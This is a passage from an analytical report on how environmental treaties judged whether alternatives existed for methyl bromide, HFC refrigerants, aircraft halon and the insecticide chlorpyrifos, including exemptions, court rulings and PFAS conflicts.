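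At an informal consultation in Buenos Aires, governments also asked for full transparency about how the committee reached its conclusions, particularly how it weighed the circumstances of each nomination. The requirement to cite evidence for every cut followed soon afterwards. Critics of the nominations could also have worried about the committee's independence, because in June 2004 five of its 39 members worked for the EPA or the US Department of Agriculture, and the EPA's own analysis supported the American nominations. Members who had helped to prepare a nomination had to leave the room when the committee discussed it.

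Gareau calls the American case "protectionism by another name". He argues that the criteria measured the harm to an industry but not whether society needed the product. In his view, this let American officials present the defence of a lucrative crop against foreign competitors, especially China, as a technical finding that alternatives were infeasible. In related work with Melanie DuPuis, he objected that nobody compared the growers' losses with the damage that continued use would do to health and the environment.

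Gareau is right that a government could satisfy the criteria by showing that growers would suffer, even if no one else gained much. The claim about motive is weaker, because China's competitive strength was in frozen berries, while the EPA's analysis concerned fresh ones. A state trying to protect its growers would also have been unlikely to cap the use of the cheapest alternative to methyl bromide. Wolverton, who works for the EPA, later found that California's restrictions held back alternatives that could otherwise have competed.

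The American government also turned down much of what its own farmers asked for. It nominated 51 per cent of the amount that Florida's strawberry growers requested for 2006 and 28 per cent for 2010. For California the share rose from 67 to 100 per cent. The township caps may explain the difference, as the EPA said, but so may the influence of California's strawberry industry, the biggest in the country.

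The critics have better evidence on the size of the losses. The EPA prepared its analysis two years or more before each season and kept the same yield estimates for all five seasons from 2006 to 2010, because it wanted to rely on multi-year studies. Wolverton concludes that those estimates were probably too pessimistic. Californian growers treated nearly 10,000 acres with 1,3-D and chloropicrin in 2006 and almost 16,000 in 2010, and production in the main strawberry districts did not suffer much. But new diseases appeared in some fields after growers gave up methyl bromide, and this made other growers slower to switch.

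Mayfield and Norman (2012), in *Moving away from methyl bromide*, compared early predictions of harm with what happened. Wolverton reports that they found rising yields, acreage, exports and revenues, and concluded that growers had avoided serious damage, partly because of the exemptions. These findings don't show how growers would have managed without exemptions, because they were still using methyl bromide on part of their land during the period studied.

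The exemptions may also have weakened the incentive to find alternatives. Julie Guthman, a social scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argues that growers felt no need for them and so fell behind in developing them (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). Decision IX/6 was supposed to prevent this by requiring research. But in 2004 the treaty's secretariat was still asking how much effort governments should count as "appropriate", so a country could meet the requirement with a research programme that changed little in the fields.

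### From 18,700 tonnes to none

Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for 2005, totalling 18,700 tonnes. They submitted one for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes, and none in 2026. The table gives the amounts the parties approved for the six largest users among developed countries, as TEAP lists them.

| Tonnes approved for | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,553 | 5,356 | 2,055 | 442 | 0 |
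| European Community | 4,393 | 245 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1,089 | 861 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 748 | 444 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | 147 | 48 | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Canada | 62 | 36 | 19 | 10 | 5 |

According to *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, by the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), governments and observers expected in 1997 that critical uses would be tiny. NRDC calls the United States the one big exception to a rapid phase-out. The table partly supports this. Europe also began with a large exemption but gave it up in four years, while the United States took twelve.

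By their own deadline in 2015, developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled uses, largely through projects that the Protocol's fund and other donors paid for. Only Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa received critical-use exemptions after the deadline, and the last was for 19 tonnes for South Africa in 2023.

The Prince Edward Island nursery was the final case. It had spent more than four years testing ways to grow plants indoors without soil, and Canada accepted that this would work and that the higher cost did not justify waiting. The nursery expected to recover its investment by 2031. The parties approved the 2.85 tonnes in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* and noted Canada's commitment not to ask again. Canada's pesticide regulator then cancelled all soil fumigation with methyl bromide, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?*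 (Farms.com, 2025).

The committee's cuts account for only a small part of the decline. In each year from 2005 to 2009, the parties approved about 85 per cent of what developed countries nominated. Over the same period, those nominations fell by two-thirds. If the review drove that fall, it was probably because governments had to apply again each year, with the previous exemption as the starting point. They also had to submit a national strategy for ending the use.

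### Quarantine and pre-shipment

The Protocol never limited one large group of methyl bromide uses, quarantine and pre-shipment treatments. Quarantine treatments kill pests that an importing country wants to keep out, and pre-shipment treatments clear goods of pests before export. Governments must report how much methyl bromide they use for these purposes, but nobody has to show that alternatives are lacking. According to TEAP, reported consumption for these purposes was about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, and India and the United States each accounted for between 1,600 and about 1,700 tonnes.

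Some of this methyl bromide goes to uses that other countries had to justify. The United States is the only party that classifies soil treatment for nursery crops as quarantine use, and it reported up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009. Canada had to submit a nomination every year to use a few tonnes at its strawberry nursery.

TEAP expects that treating some quarantine pests will require methyl bromide for a long time. It does not expect this for pre-shipment treatment, where heat, cold, irradiation and several other gases work at least as well and are safer. Exporters in Yokohama heat used cars to 60°C for ten minutes to kill a stink bug that New Zealand wants to exclude, while exporters in Kenya fumigate with methyl bromide against the same insect.

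Critical uses of methyl bromide were reviewed every year and disappeared, while quarantine use had no such review and continued. This comparison can't separate the effect of examining alternatives from the effect of the ban. Critical uses were exceptions to the ban, so a grower who failed the test lost the chemical, whereas quarantine users faced no ban.

Quarantine users also have less freedom to switch, because the importing country decides which treatments it will accept. India requires methyl bromide for logs from Uruguay, so a Uruguayan exporter can't use a substitute for that market, however good it is. But China accepts logs from New Zealand that have been treated with phosphine gas in the ship's hold or, if carried on deck, stripped of bark. TEAP estimates that the phosphine treatment already replaces about 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year. An alternative becomes available to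 an exporter when a foreign government approves it, and an annual review of the exporter's own country could not have secured that approval.

It is also somewhat unclear how completely the reviewed uses disappeared. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the entire American exemption for 2005. The United States still produced or imported another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, although Decision IX/6 permits new production only when stocks are insufficient. One possible reason is that the stocks were privately owned, and owners could have kept some for quarantine work or customers abroad. But growers could also draw on old stocks as their exemptions shrank, and TEAP warns against treating each year's lower exemption as proof that farmers had adopted alternatives.

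Only countries that apply for critical uses have to report their stocks. TEAP estimated in 2024 that unreported stocks might total about 1,000 tonnes, and its 2026 report mentions surveys that found methyl bromide in use where no exemption applied. Chinese publications describe unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. If those come from fumigation, they are comparable to all reported quarantine use.

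Atmospheric measurements provide a check that does not depend on government reports. The concentration of methyl bromide fell as controlled uses declined, though the fall has slowed or stopped since about 2019. Most of the reduction in fumigation was therefore real, even if some farmers were using up old stocks. The measurements do not establish that the alternatives review caused the reduction.

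New Zealand managed a similar reduction in quarantine use without any such review, from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024. Tighter limits on exposure led ports to capture the gas after use, which doubled the cost of fumigation and made stripping the bark from logs competitive. Part of the reduction only moved the use elsewhere, because some logs are now treated with methyl bromide when they arrive in India. In the United States, the chemical's price or scarcity may soon have a similar effect, as the country's only producer has said that it will stop making methyl bromide at the end of 2026.

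## Refrigerants and aircraft halon: substitutes with hazards of their own

The arguments over methyl bromide were mostly about whether the substitutes worked. Refrigerator and air conditioner manufacturers had substitutes that worked well, but each new refrigerant had a hazard that regulators gave little weight when they accepted it, and the industry has had to change refrigerants several times. Aircraft makers have changed much less and still protect engines and cargo holds with a halon that developed countries stopped producing at the start of 1994, except for exempted uses.

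Nearly all cooling equipment works by vapour compression. A compressor squeezes a gas, the refrigerant, until it condenses and gives off heat outside the room or cabinet. The liquid then passes through a valve, evaporates inside and absorbs heat. Some refrigerant escapes from this closed circuit through leaks, careless repairs and scrapping, so its effects outside the machine matter too.

### From CFCs to HFOs

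Household refrigerators in the 1920s used sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia, all of them toxic, and leaks killed people in their homes. The chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed CFC-12, which does not burn and is not poisonous in ordinary use. Midgley demonstrated this to an audience of chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Toxicity and flammability were the dangers people then associated with refrigerants. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone.

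Chemists then changed the molecule step by step. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which makes them break down sooner, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine at all. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) have a carbon-carbon double bond, and most break down in the air within days or weeks. The table shows each chemical's ozone damage relative to the same weight of CFC-11, and its warming over 100 years relative to the same weight of carbon dioxide.

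| Refrigerant | Ozone damage | Warming | Why it counted as safer | Hazard given little or no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | Not toxic or flammable | Ozone loss and warming |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | Much less ozone loss | Warming |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | No ozone loss | Warming |
| R-410A, a blend of two HFCs | 0 | 2,088 | No ozone loss | Warming |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Less than 1 | Almost no warming | A persistent breakdown product |

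Whether these steps were regrettable substitutions depends on which chemicals and which hazard one compares. HFC-134a causes no ozone loss and about 13 per cent as much warming per kilogram as CFC-12, so replacing CFC-12 with it was a clear gain. But R-410A, which replaced HCFC-22 in many home air conditioners, causes about 15 per cent more warming per kilogram than HCFC-22.

When the EPA accepted HFC-134a for many uses in 1994, it acknowledged that HFCs could warm the climate. But it was comparing them with CFCs, which caused more warming and also depleted ozone. HFC-134a would have looked worse in a comparison with hydrocarbons. A German company had been selling refrigerators since 1993 that used isobutane, a hydrocarbon that causes very little warming. The EPA accepted isobutane for household refrigerators only in 2011, with a strict limit on the amount in each appliance because it burns.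 TEAP now describes the worldwide move from HFC-134a to isobutane in these appliances as well established.

Every refrigerant has some drawback. Propane burns, ammonia is toxic, carbon dioxide needs very high pressure, and many of the newer fluorinated refrigerants are mildly flammable. Manufacturers have gone back to some of the hazards that CFC-12 was supposed to remove, which they control with smaller amounts of refrigerant, leak detection and trained technicians. TEAP reports a chronic shortage of those technicians and uneven enforcement of safety standards. It has also heard of small foam manufacturers in Asia using hydrocarbons without clear safety measures. A flammable substitute may therefore be the safer choice for a large factory but a worse one for a workshop that lacks the equipment to handle it.

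### How the Kigali Amendment turned HFCs into controlled substances

The Montreal Protocol originally did not limit HFCs, whose use was growing largely because the Protocol had banned the chemicals they replaced. Scientists estimated that unchecked growth could add up to half a degree of warming by the end of the century. The parties agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to add 18 HFCs to the treaty's list of controlled substances, and the amendment took effect in 2019.

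Most developed countries must cut their HFC production and consumption by 70 per cent from a baseline by 2029, 80 per cent by 2034 and 85 per cent by 2036. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), most developing countries must make a 10 per cent cut by 2029 and a 30 per cent cut by 2035. A smaller group, including India and several Gulf states, freezes its use in 2028 and makes its first 10 per cent cut by 2032. By April 2026, 125 of the 144 developing countries in the treaty had ratified the amendment. European Union law goes further, requiring a cut of more than 87 per cent by 2029 and a phase-out by 2050.

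Unlike the bans on CFCs and methyl bromide, the Kigali Amendment phases HFCs down. Each country has an allowance measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, and the amendment does not set which uses must give up HFCs first, so nobody has to judge, use by use, whether an alternative exists. Users who can switch cheaply are likely to do so, and the rest compete for what remains.

The arrangement is hard on users who need an HFC with a high warming figure. An allowance that covers one tonne of HFC-227ea, a fire suppressant with a warming figure of 3,220, would cover almost five tonnes of the refrigerant HFC-32, which has a figure of 675. Producers therefore have a reason to make the refrigerant. TEAP once expected the first 10 per cent cut to have little effect on fire protection, but these suppressants became more expensive and harder to get much sooner than it had predicted. In some applications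 they are the only alternatives to halon, according to TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), a July presentation to governments. A cap on the total saves regulators from judging thousands of uses, but it gives no special protection to users who have no alternative.

### Can a firm that has switched be made to switch again?

In 1990 the US Congress added Section 612 to the Clean Air Act to govern the replacement of ozone-depleting substances. The EPA must prohibit firms from using a substitute that may harm health or the environment if the agency has identified another option that reduces the overall risk and is "currently or potentially available". The agency does this through the Significant New Alternatives Policy programme, or SNAP, which publishes lists of acceptable and unacceptable substitutes for each use. Producers must notify the EPA at least 90 days before they sell a new substitute.

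Because the test is comparative, a substitute can become unacceptable when something better arrives, even if no one has discovered anything new about the substitute itself. In 2015 the EPA decided that this had happened to several HFCs and moved them to the unacceptable list for particular uses. For example, carmakers would have to stop using HFC-134a in the air conditioning of new cars from the 2021 model year. Two companies that made HFCs, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued.

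In August 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, decided *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA*, a case that depended on the meaning of "replace". The EPA argued that a manufacturer replaces an ozone-depleting substance every time it uses the substitute, so the agency could intervene at any point. The court disagreed, two to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush once, at noon on 20 January 2009, and did not replace him again each time he walked into the Oval Office. In the same way, a firm that had switched from CFCs to HFCs had already replaced the CFCs, and section 612 gave the EPA no power to make it switch again.

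The court did allow the EPA to reclassify HFCs because of their effect on the climate, and to stop firms that still used ozone-depleting substances from switching to HFCs. It left open whether the agency could withdraw its past approvals retroactively or act under other laws. Judge Robert Wilkins, dissenting in part, thought "replace" was ambiguous and that the court should have accepted the EPA's reading.

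The ruling oddly let a company that had already adopted HFCs continue to use them, while a competitor still using HCFCs would have to go straight to something better. There is a case for protecting firms that invested in equipment because a regulator had approved the chemical, but the court's reading protected them indefinitely, whatever alternatives appeared later. If a regulator can judge a substitute only once, it has to foresee every hazard and every future alternative at that moment.

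In 2018 the EPA stopped applying its HFC restrictions to anyone, including firms that had not yet switched from ozone-depleting substances. The same court struck this down in 2020 because the agency had not asked for public comment first. That December Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85 per cent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The act also lets the EPA restrict the use of an HFC in a given sector, whether or not a firm has already switched. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

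Under the new law, the EPA must still consider, as far as practicable, whether substitutes are available before it restricts a use, taking account of safety, affordability, building codes and the cost of training contractors. The act also reserved HFC allowances for six applications, including inhalers, semiconductor manufacture and fire suppression on aircraft, and required the EPA to review them at least every five years. In 2023 an EPA rule limited global warming potential to 700 for new home air conditioners, which excludes R-410A, and to 150 for most foams. In October 2025 the agency proposed relaxing some of the rule's limits.

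### Cooling without vapour compression

The repeated changes in refrigerant raise the question of whether buildings could be cooled without vapour compression. Such a not-in-kind alternative would avoid the need to find another fluid for the compressor.

Absorption and adsorption machines come closest. They use heat in place of a mechanical compressor. A liquid absorbs the refrigerant vapour, or a porous solid adsorbs it on its surface, and heat then drives the vapour out again. Water can serve as the refrigerant. Researchers are also working on caloric materials, which are solids that change temperature when magnetised, stretched or squeezed. These materials wear out, waste energy in each cycle, need strong fields or high pressures, and are difficult to manufacture.

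In May 2026 TEAP reported that most of these technologies cannot yet replace vapour compression for comfort cooling, which means cooling rooms for the people in them. The report's summary makes an exception for absorption and adsorption, but the technical chapter concludes that none of the technologies it assessed can replace vapour compression for this purpose, although absorption and adsorption are past the research stage. Commercial use is mainly in industry and a few niches.

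The finding concerns a machine that can fully replace an air conditioner. If the function is to keep people comfortable, there are other ways to do part of it. TEAP estimates that insulation, shading and similar measures can cut the demand for cooling by about 30 per cent. A building owner who adds shutters will probably still need an air conditioner, but a smaller one with less refrigerant. An assessor who looks only for complete replacements would miss these partial measures, which together could reduce HFC use considerably.

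### Halon 1301 in aircraft

Halon 1301 is a gas that puts out fires at low concentrations, weighs little for the protection it gives and leaves no residue. It also does at least ten times as much damage to the ozone layer as the same weight of CFC-11. Fires in flight are rare but can kill everyone on board, so aviation authorities set strict requirements for any replacement.

Halon was easier to replace in hand-held extinguishers because they are not built into the aircraft. They used a different halon, 1211, which manufacturers could replace with the chemical 2-BTP without redesigning the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has required the change in newly built aircraft since 2018.

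Engines and cargo holds have fixed fire-suppression systems built into the aircraft. More than 30 years of research have not produced a ready replacement for halon 1301 in either place, even for new designs. The only candidate for cargo holds is a half-and-half blend of 2-BTP and carbon dioxide. TEAP's report describes the blend in one chapter as listed under the EPA's SNAP programme, but elsewhere as only proposed. An EPA listing would not be enough for the blend to be used on aircraft. No aircraft manufacturer has approved it, and no aviation authority had certified it for cargo holds by May 2026. Other fire suppressants, such as inert gases, need more cylinders and more space and add weight.

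A late substitute can prolong the need for halon by decades because aircraft designs stay in use for so long. A new aircraft takes over ten years to design, and the choice of fire suppressant comes early. Production may continue for 20 or 30 years, and each aircraft flies for another 20 to 30. A decision to use halon can therefore create a need for it that lasts more than 60 years. TEAP knows of no new suppressants in development and expects that any new one would take at least a decade to reach the market.

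ICAO had set 2024 as the date after which entirely new aircraft designs could not use halon in their cargo holds. In autumn 2025 its member states asked its Council to propose a later date. TEAP treats the 2024 deadline as gone and notes that this has reduced the pressure to find an alternative.

### Living on recycled stock

Since developed countries stopped producing halon, airlines have relied on supplies that specialist companies recover from old equipment, clean and resell. TEAP rightly counts this as a success, because users who needed halon have been able to get it for 30 years without new production. But the stock is finite, and TEAP's estimates of how long it will last have become less reassuring.

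| Year of estimate | All halon 1301 (tonnes) | Available stock (tonnes) | Expected run-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | About 31,000 | About 4,200–8,600 | 2031–2039 |

TEAP based its latest range, which it also gives as 2035 plus or minus four years, on 20 scenarios with different assumptions about stocks and leakage, discarding those that required implausibly high losses. A lot of halon 1301 will still exist when the supply on the market runs out. More than half of the total is in Japan, and much of the rest is in military, oil and gas or nuclear installations. When one of these installations leaks or discharges halon, its owner replaces it from the stock on the market, so that stock shrinks much faster than the total.

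Aviation adds to the demand. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the present fleet contains about 2,300 tonnes of halon and that new aircraft need about 175 tonnes a year. Existing aircraft also lose halon through leaks, false alarms and contamination during maintenance. In one of TEAP's plausible scenarios, they lose roughly 12 per cent of the installed amount each year, or some 300 tonnes.

A 2015 estimate suggested that shipbreaking could yield 200 to 300 tonnes of halon a year, but India and Bangladesh reported only 22 tonnes over three years. TEAP found that shipowners often remove the valuable cylinders beforehand to use as spares, and that thieves take others on the way to the breaking yard.

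Aviation industry representatives have told TEAP that they intend to seek an essential-use nomination for new halon. TEAP reports this without endorsing it, and thinks the request would fail in the near term because enough recycled halon still exists, which is also why the first halon nominations failed in 1993 and 1994. This reason for refusal will weaken as stocks fall. The annual nomination procedure also suits aviation badly, because a government would have to state how much halon its country needs. Airliners' halon systems are serviced at 123 major sites in 71 countries, so no single government can easily predict its share.

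Recycled halon gave aviation time to develop a substitute, but also made it easier to go without one. An entirely new aircraft whose design starts now would enter service around the time TEAP expects halon supplies to run out.

### When one law's alternative is another law's hazard

A further problem with 2-BTP, the leading halon replacement, is that most definitions count it among the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a very large class of chemicals with strong carbon-fluorine bonds. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* says they do not degrade easily in the environment. The EU is considering a restriction under REACH that would cover about 14,000 of them, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*.

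The European Chemicals Agency's two committees supported a broad restriction on PFAS in March 2026. The committee for risk assessment adopted its final opinion on 2 March. The committee for socio-economic analysis agreed a draft on 10 March and invited comments until 25 May. Both accepted that some uses would need exceptions. SpecialChem's *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS* (2026) explains that these uses should continue where an immediate ban would do more harm than good. The socio-economic committee's draft recommended a 12-year exception for 2-BTP in hand-held extinguishers on aircraft, but none for the blend that might replace halon in cargo holds.

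A law meant to protect the environment could favour halon because of how PFAS are defined. Under the widely used definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a chemical is generally a PFAS if it has a carbon atom bonded to three fluorine atoms, or to two if the carbon is in the middle of a chain, and that carbon has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached. 2-BTP has such a carbon atom, but halon 1301 is not a PFAS because its only carbon atom is bonded to bromine. HFC-32 also falls outside the definition, while HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf fall within it.

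Concern about PFAS rules is already affecting companies' decisions. TEAP reports that it was part of the reason a developer withdrew a possible replacement for halon and high-warming HFCs. Some nuclear plants are still installing recycled HFC-227ea instead of a suppressant with far less effect on the climate, because they doubt they could buy the newer one for the next 50 years. Aviation representatives likewise doubt that the cargo-hold blend has a long-term future. Their concern is reasonable, but it can't explain most of the delay, because national authorities proposed the EU restriction only in 2023, almost three decades after halon production ended in developed countries.

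The dispute over refrigerants centres on trifluoroacetic acid, or TFA, which forms when HFO-1234yf and some HFCs break down in the air. TFA is extremely persistent and dissolves in water. *Maximising the Montreal Protocol's potential for urgent global climate action*, a briefing to governments from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, warns of "another regrettable F-gas substitution". It argues that ordinary water treatment cannot remove TFA at a reasonable cost and that TFA may harm reproduction. It also accuses TEAP of pitting ozone and climate protection against protection from PFAS. TEAP objects to regulating chemicals by their structure alone, and cites a finding by the Montreal Protocol's environmental panel that current concentrations of TFA in surface water pose minimal risk to people.

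These positions are more compatible than they look. The finding about current concentrations may well be right, but TFA accumulates, so the finding will need checking for as long as emissions continue. The campaigners have a strong point about persistence, because TFA, like CFCs, would be hard to remove if it later proved harmful.

The Environmental Investigation Agency also argues that HFOs might partly turn into HFC-23, a greenhouse gas with a warming figure of 14,700, and that this would "entirely undermine" their climate benefit. That conclusion seems too strong. If one molecule in a hundred of HFO-1234ze(E), an HFO used in foams and new inhalers, became HFC-23, the HFO's effective warming figure would rise from near 1 to about 90. That is a serious correction, but 90 is still far below HFC-134a's 1,430. The group's objection to factory emissions may matter more. Some HFO production uses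 carbon tetrachloride, which damages ozone, and about 8,000 tonnes of it escaped from its use in chemical manufacture worldwide in 2022.

Fluorine-free refrigerants would avoid TFA, and the campaigners consider them ready for use. TEAP agrees that they work safely in many applications, but sees limits to their use in large systems, crowded buildings and some climates. A broad restriction could also affect these refrigerants, because the machines that run on propane, ammonia or carbon dioxide contain seals, valves and wiring insulation made of fluorinated plastics.

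Some American states have tried to prevent their PFAS laws from conflicting with the Montreal Protocol. New Mexico exempts refrigerants that the EPA has accepted under SNAP, so a federal judgement about ozone substitutes now determines which PFAS refrigerants are acceptable there. Maine has postponed its ban for cooling equipment and refrigerants until 2040. Minnesota's starts in 2032, but users can apply for an exemption if a use is "currently unavoidable", which in effect means testing whether alternatives exist.

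In the EU, the socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The Commission can now propose a PFAS restriction for member states to vote on, and the legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Lobbying continues, with the chemical industry arguing that refrigerants would face double regulation because the EU already limits fluorinated gases. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe replies in *DUH entlarvt Falschaussagen der Chemieindustrie zur Beschränkung von PFAS* that 40,000 tonnes of refrigerants a year are still unregulated.

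The exception for aircraft extinguishers will become law only if the Commission and the member states adopt it. If they keep the 12-year period, airlines flying under EU rules would need another substitute to replace the current halon alternative by about 2040. Development would have to start almost immediately because certification takes so long.

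## Chlorpyrifos and DDT under the Stockholm Convention

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers spray on rice, cotton, citrus trees and many other crops. Builders use it against termites, and cattle owners use it against ticks. Dow Chemical first sold it in 1965. World production is now about 50,000 tonnes a year, led by China and India. Chlorpyrifos attacks the nervous system in people as well as insects. Researchers have linked exposure before birth and in childhood to attention disorders and impaired mental and motor development, according to IPEN's *Guide to New POPs* (2025), a briefing from an international network that campaigns against toxic chemicals. Researchers have also found chlorpyrifos in breast milk and in Arctic seals.

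In 2024 a working group of POPRC, the Stockholm Convention's review committee, could not identify any use of chlorpyrifos that lacked alternatives. A year later the parties agreed to eliminate the chemical but exempted 22 uses. The treaty still permits DDT, an older insecticide, for malaria control, under a different test of alternatives.

### From screening to Annex F

Governments nominate the 31 experts who sit on POPRC. The members first check whether a chemical meets the screening criteria in Annex D, which are persistence, build-up in living things, long-distance travel and harmful effects. They then use the risk profile under Annex E to decide whether the chemical's long-distance travel is likely to do enough damage to warrant global action. They consider alternatives under Annex F only if the chemical passes both steps.

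The European Union proposed listing chlorpyrifos in June 2021, and the committee agreed in January 2022 that it met the screening criteria. Some members then questioned how severe its effects were, which delayed the risk profile by a year, according to the *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks. The committee adopted the profile in October 2023. For the Annex F stage, 18 governments and six observers sent in information.

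Annex F has six headings for alternatives: technical feasibility, costs (including environmental and health costs), efficacy, risk, availability and accessibility. The Stockholm Convention calls this an "indicative list". It doesn't weight the headings or set a threshold, such as a maximum acceptable price or a minimum share of users who must be able to switch, but it does call for "due regard for the differing capabilities and conditions among the Parties". The methyl bromide committee at least had a rule of thumb for how much income a grower could lose. Two members can apply Annex F correctly and still disagree about whether to accept an alternative that costs three times as much.

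### The method in the 2009 guidance

The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's 2009 guidance offers a method, but it is only advisory. Assessors begin by asking manufacturers, importers, users and waste firms what the chemical does for them and, if possible, what share of the total goes to each use. They need specific answers because the treaty's exemptions name particular uses. They also estimate how much of the chemical reaches the environment. For a pesticide, they should assume that all or most of it does, so it causes more concern than a chemical sealed inside an industrial process.

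Assessors should next list everything that could perform an equivalent function. The list should include methods that use no chemicals, such as integrated pest management, in which farmers combine measures like crop rotation and natural predators and spray only if these fail. The guidance recommends consulting farmers, hospitals and other end-users, because they are best placed to choose. For pesticides, assessors may also consider whether pests could become resistant to the alternative.

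Assessors then check each candidate's feasibility, efficacy, availability and accessibility. They should also consider future supply, since a product that is plentiful now may run short once everyone needs it. Next, they screen the candidates for hazards and compare costs and benefits. Many effects have no reliable figures, and the guidance warns against favouring an effect merely because someone has put a number on it. This warning matters for a chemical like chlorpyrifos because a fall in farm income is much easier to measure than damage to children's brains.

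In its first step, the working group on chlorpyrifos could list the uses but did not have enough data to say how much chlorpyrifos went to each. Governments therefore could not tell whether an exemption would cover a small part of world consumption or most of it.

### When is an alternative "safer"?

POPRC counts an alternative as safer if it either reduces the potential for harm or "has not been shown to meet" the Annex D criteria. On its own, the second condition would admit untested chemicals and chemicals that tests have shown to be dangerous in ways that don't meet the criteria.

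Oman suggested replacing chlorpyrifos with a close relative, chlorpyrifos-methyl, which breaks down faster and so might not count as a persistent pollutant. But it disrupts the same nerve enzyme, and farmers would need more of it for the same effect. Chlorpyrifos could have passed as a safer alternative to some other pesticide until January 2022, when the committee found that it met the criteria for a persistent pollutant.

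The rest of the guidance excludes most such cases. Assessors should confirm that the alternative does not meet the Annex D criteria. If they cannot do a full risk assessment, they should collect enough information to show that the alternative has no properties of serious concern, such as causing cancer or harming reproduction, development or the nervous system. It must also pose considerably less risk than the old chemical. Chlorpyrifos-methyl would probably fail because of its effect on nerves. An untested chemical would not pass until someone had gathered this evidence.

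A chemical should not qualify as a safer alternative merely because nobody has shown it to be a persistent pollutant. The guidance is weak where evidence is missing and the committee still has to decide. It suggests computer models that estimate toxicity from a molecule's structure, which are quick and cheap, but it does not tell the committee to reject a candidate for lack of data.

Under the stricter reading, a rule against serious harm to the nervous system could exclude a large share of insecticides, because many work by attacking nerves or muscles. Whether safer alternatives exist would then depend largely on methods that use no insecticide.

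### Alternatives by crop and pest

The POPs Review Committee's *Draft risk management evaluation* (2024) matched alternatives to the uses that governments had described as hard to replace.

| Use of chlorpyrifos | Who stressed the need for it | Alternatives the working group listed |
|---|---|---|
| Locusts | India | A fungus that infects only locusts and related insects |
| Rice pests | China | Ducks kept in the paddies; diamide insecticides against caterpillars |
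| Citrus pests | China | Substitutes that China had identified but considered uneconomic |
| Ticks and other parasites on cattle | Kenya | Several other insecticides; a fungus that attacks ticks |
| Sucking insects on cotton | India | Imidacloprid and other insecticides; integrated pest management |
| Termites and wood borers | India | Imidacloprid; borates; barriers of packed granite |
| Mosquitoes that carry malaria | India | Other insecticides; treated bed nets; indoor spraying |

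The evidence behind these entries varies widely. The case for the locust fungus is strong. Australia, China and Somalia have used it successfully, it costs about as much as chemical alternatives, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ranks it as the preferred option. For rice, the working group cited An Giang province in Vietnam, where almost 78 per cent of rice farmers used integrated pest management in 2020. Farmers there who used one such method cut their production costs by 10 per cent and made 10 per cent more profit than traditional farms. The suggestions for cattle were weaker because they included DEET, which repels pests but doesn't kill them.

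Chlorpyrifos kills many kinds of insect, while many of the newer products kill only a few, so a farmer with several pests may have to buy several products to replace it. The working group acknowledged that this made it difficult to find suitable alternatives for every use, and that it could not always compare how well the alternatives worked.

Its conclusion that every use had an alternative therefore relied heavily on what governments had already done. Chlorpyrifos was illegal in 42 countries with a wide range of climates. Sri Lanka had banned it completely, while Egypt allowed it only on cotton and Malaysia only against urban pests. This is good evidence that farming can continue without chlorpyrifos. But a ban shows only that a government was prepared to accept the consequences, and the working group had little information on how yields or incomes changed afterwards. Egypt and Malaysia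 had also each kept a use that other governments said was hard to replace.

Alternatives to chlorpyrifos cost more in some cases and less in others. In India, a single spray of chlorpyrifos cost between $0.20 and $2.40 a hectare, and the alternatives cost three to ten times as much. These figures came from the Indian government and the country's pesticide manufacturers, who had an interest in the outcome, although they took the prices from an official database. A Californian study estimated that alternatives for key crops cost 35 to 400 per cent more. On American hazelnuts, however, imidacloprid cost $12 a hectare, compared with $27 for chlorpyrifos.

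A comparison of spray prices also leaves out changes in what the farmer can sell. A programme in Colombia used a fungus against the coffee berry borer and stopped using the insecticides chlorpyrifos and endosulfan within three years. The cost of controlling the borer fell by two-thirds. The harvest fell by about 10 per cent, but the share that growers could sell as speciality coffee rose from 50 to 86 per cent. Indian cotton farmers who gave up most pesticides saved about $250 per hectare a year but harvested roughly 20 per cent less.

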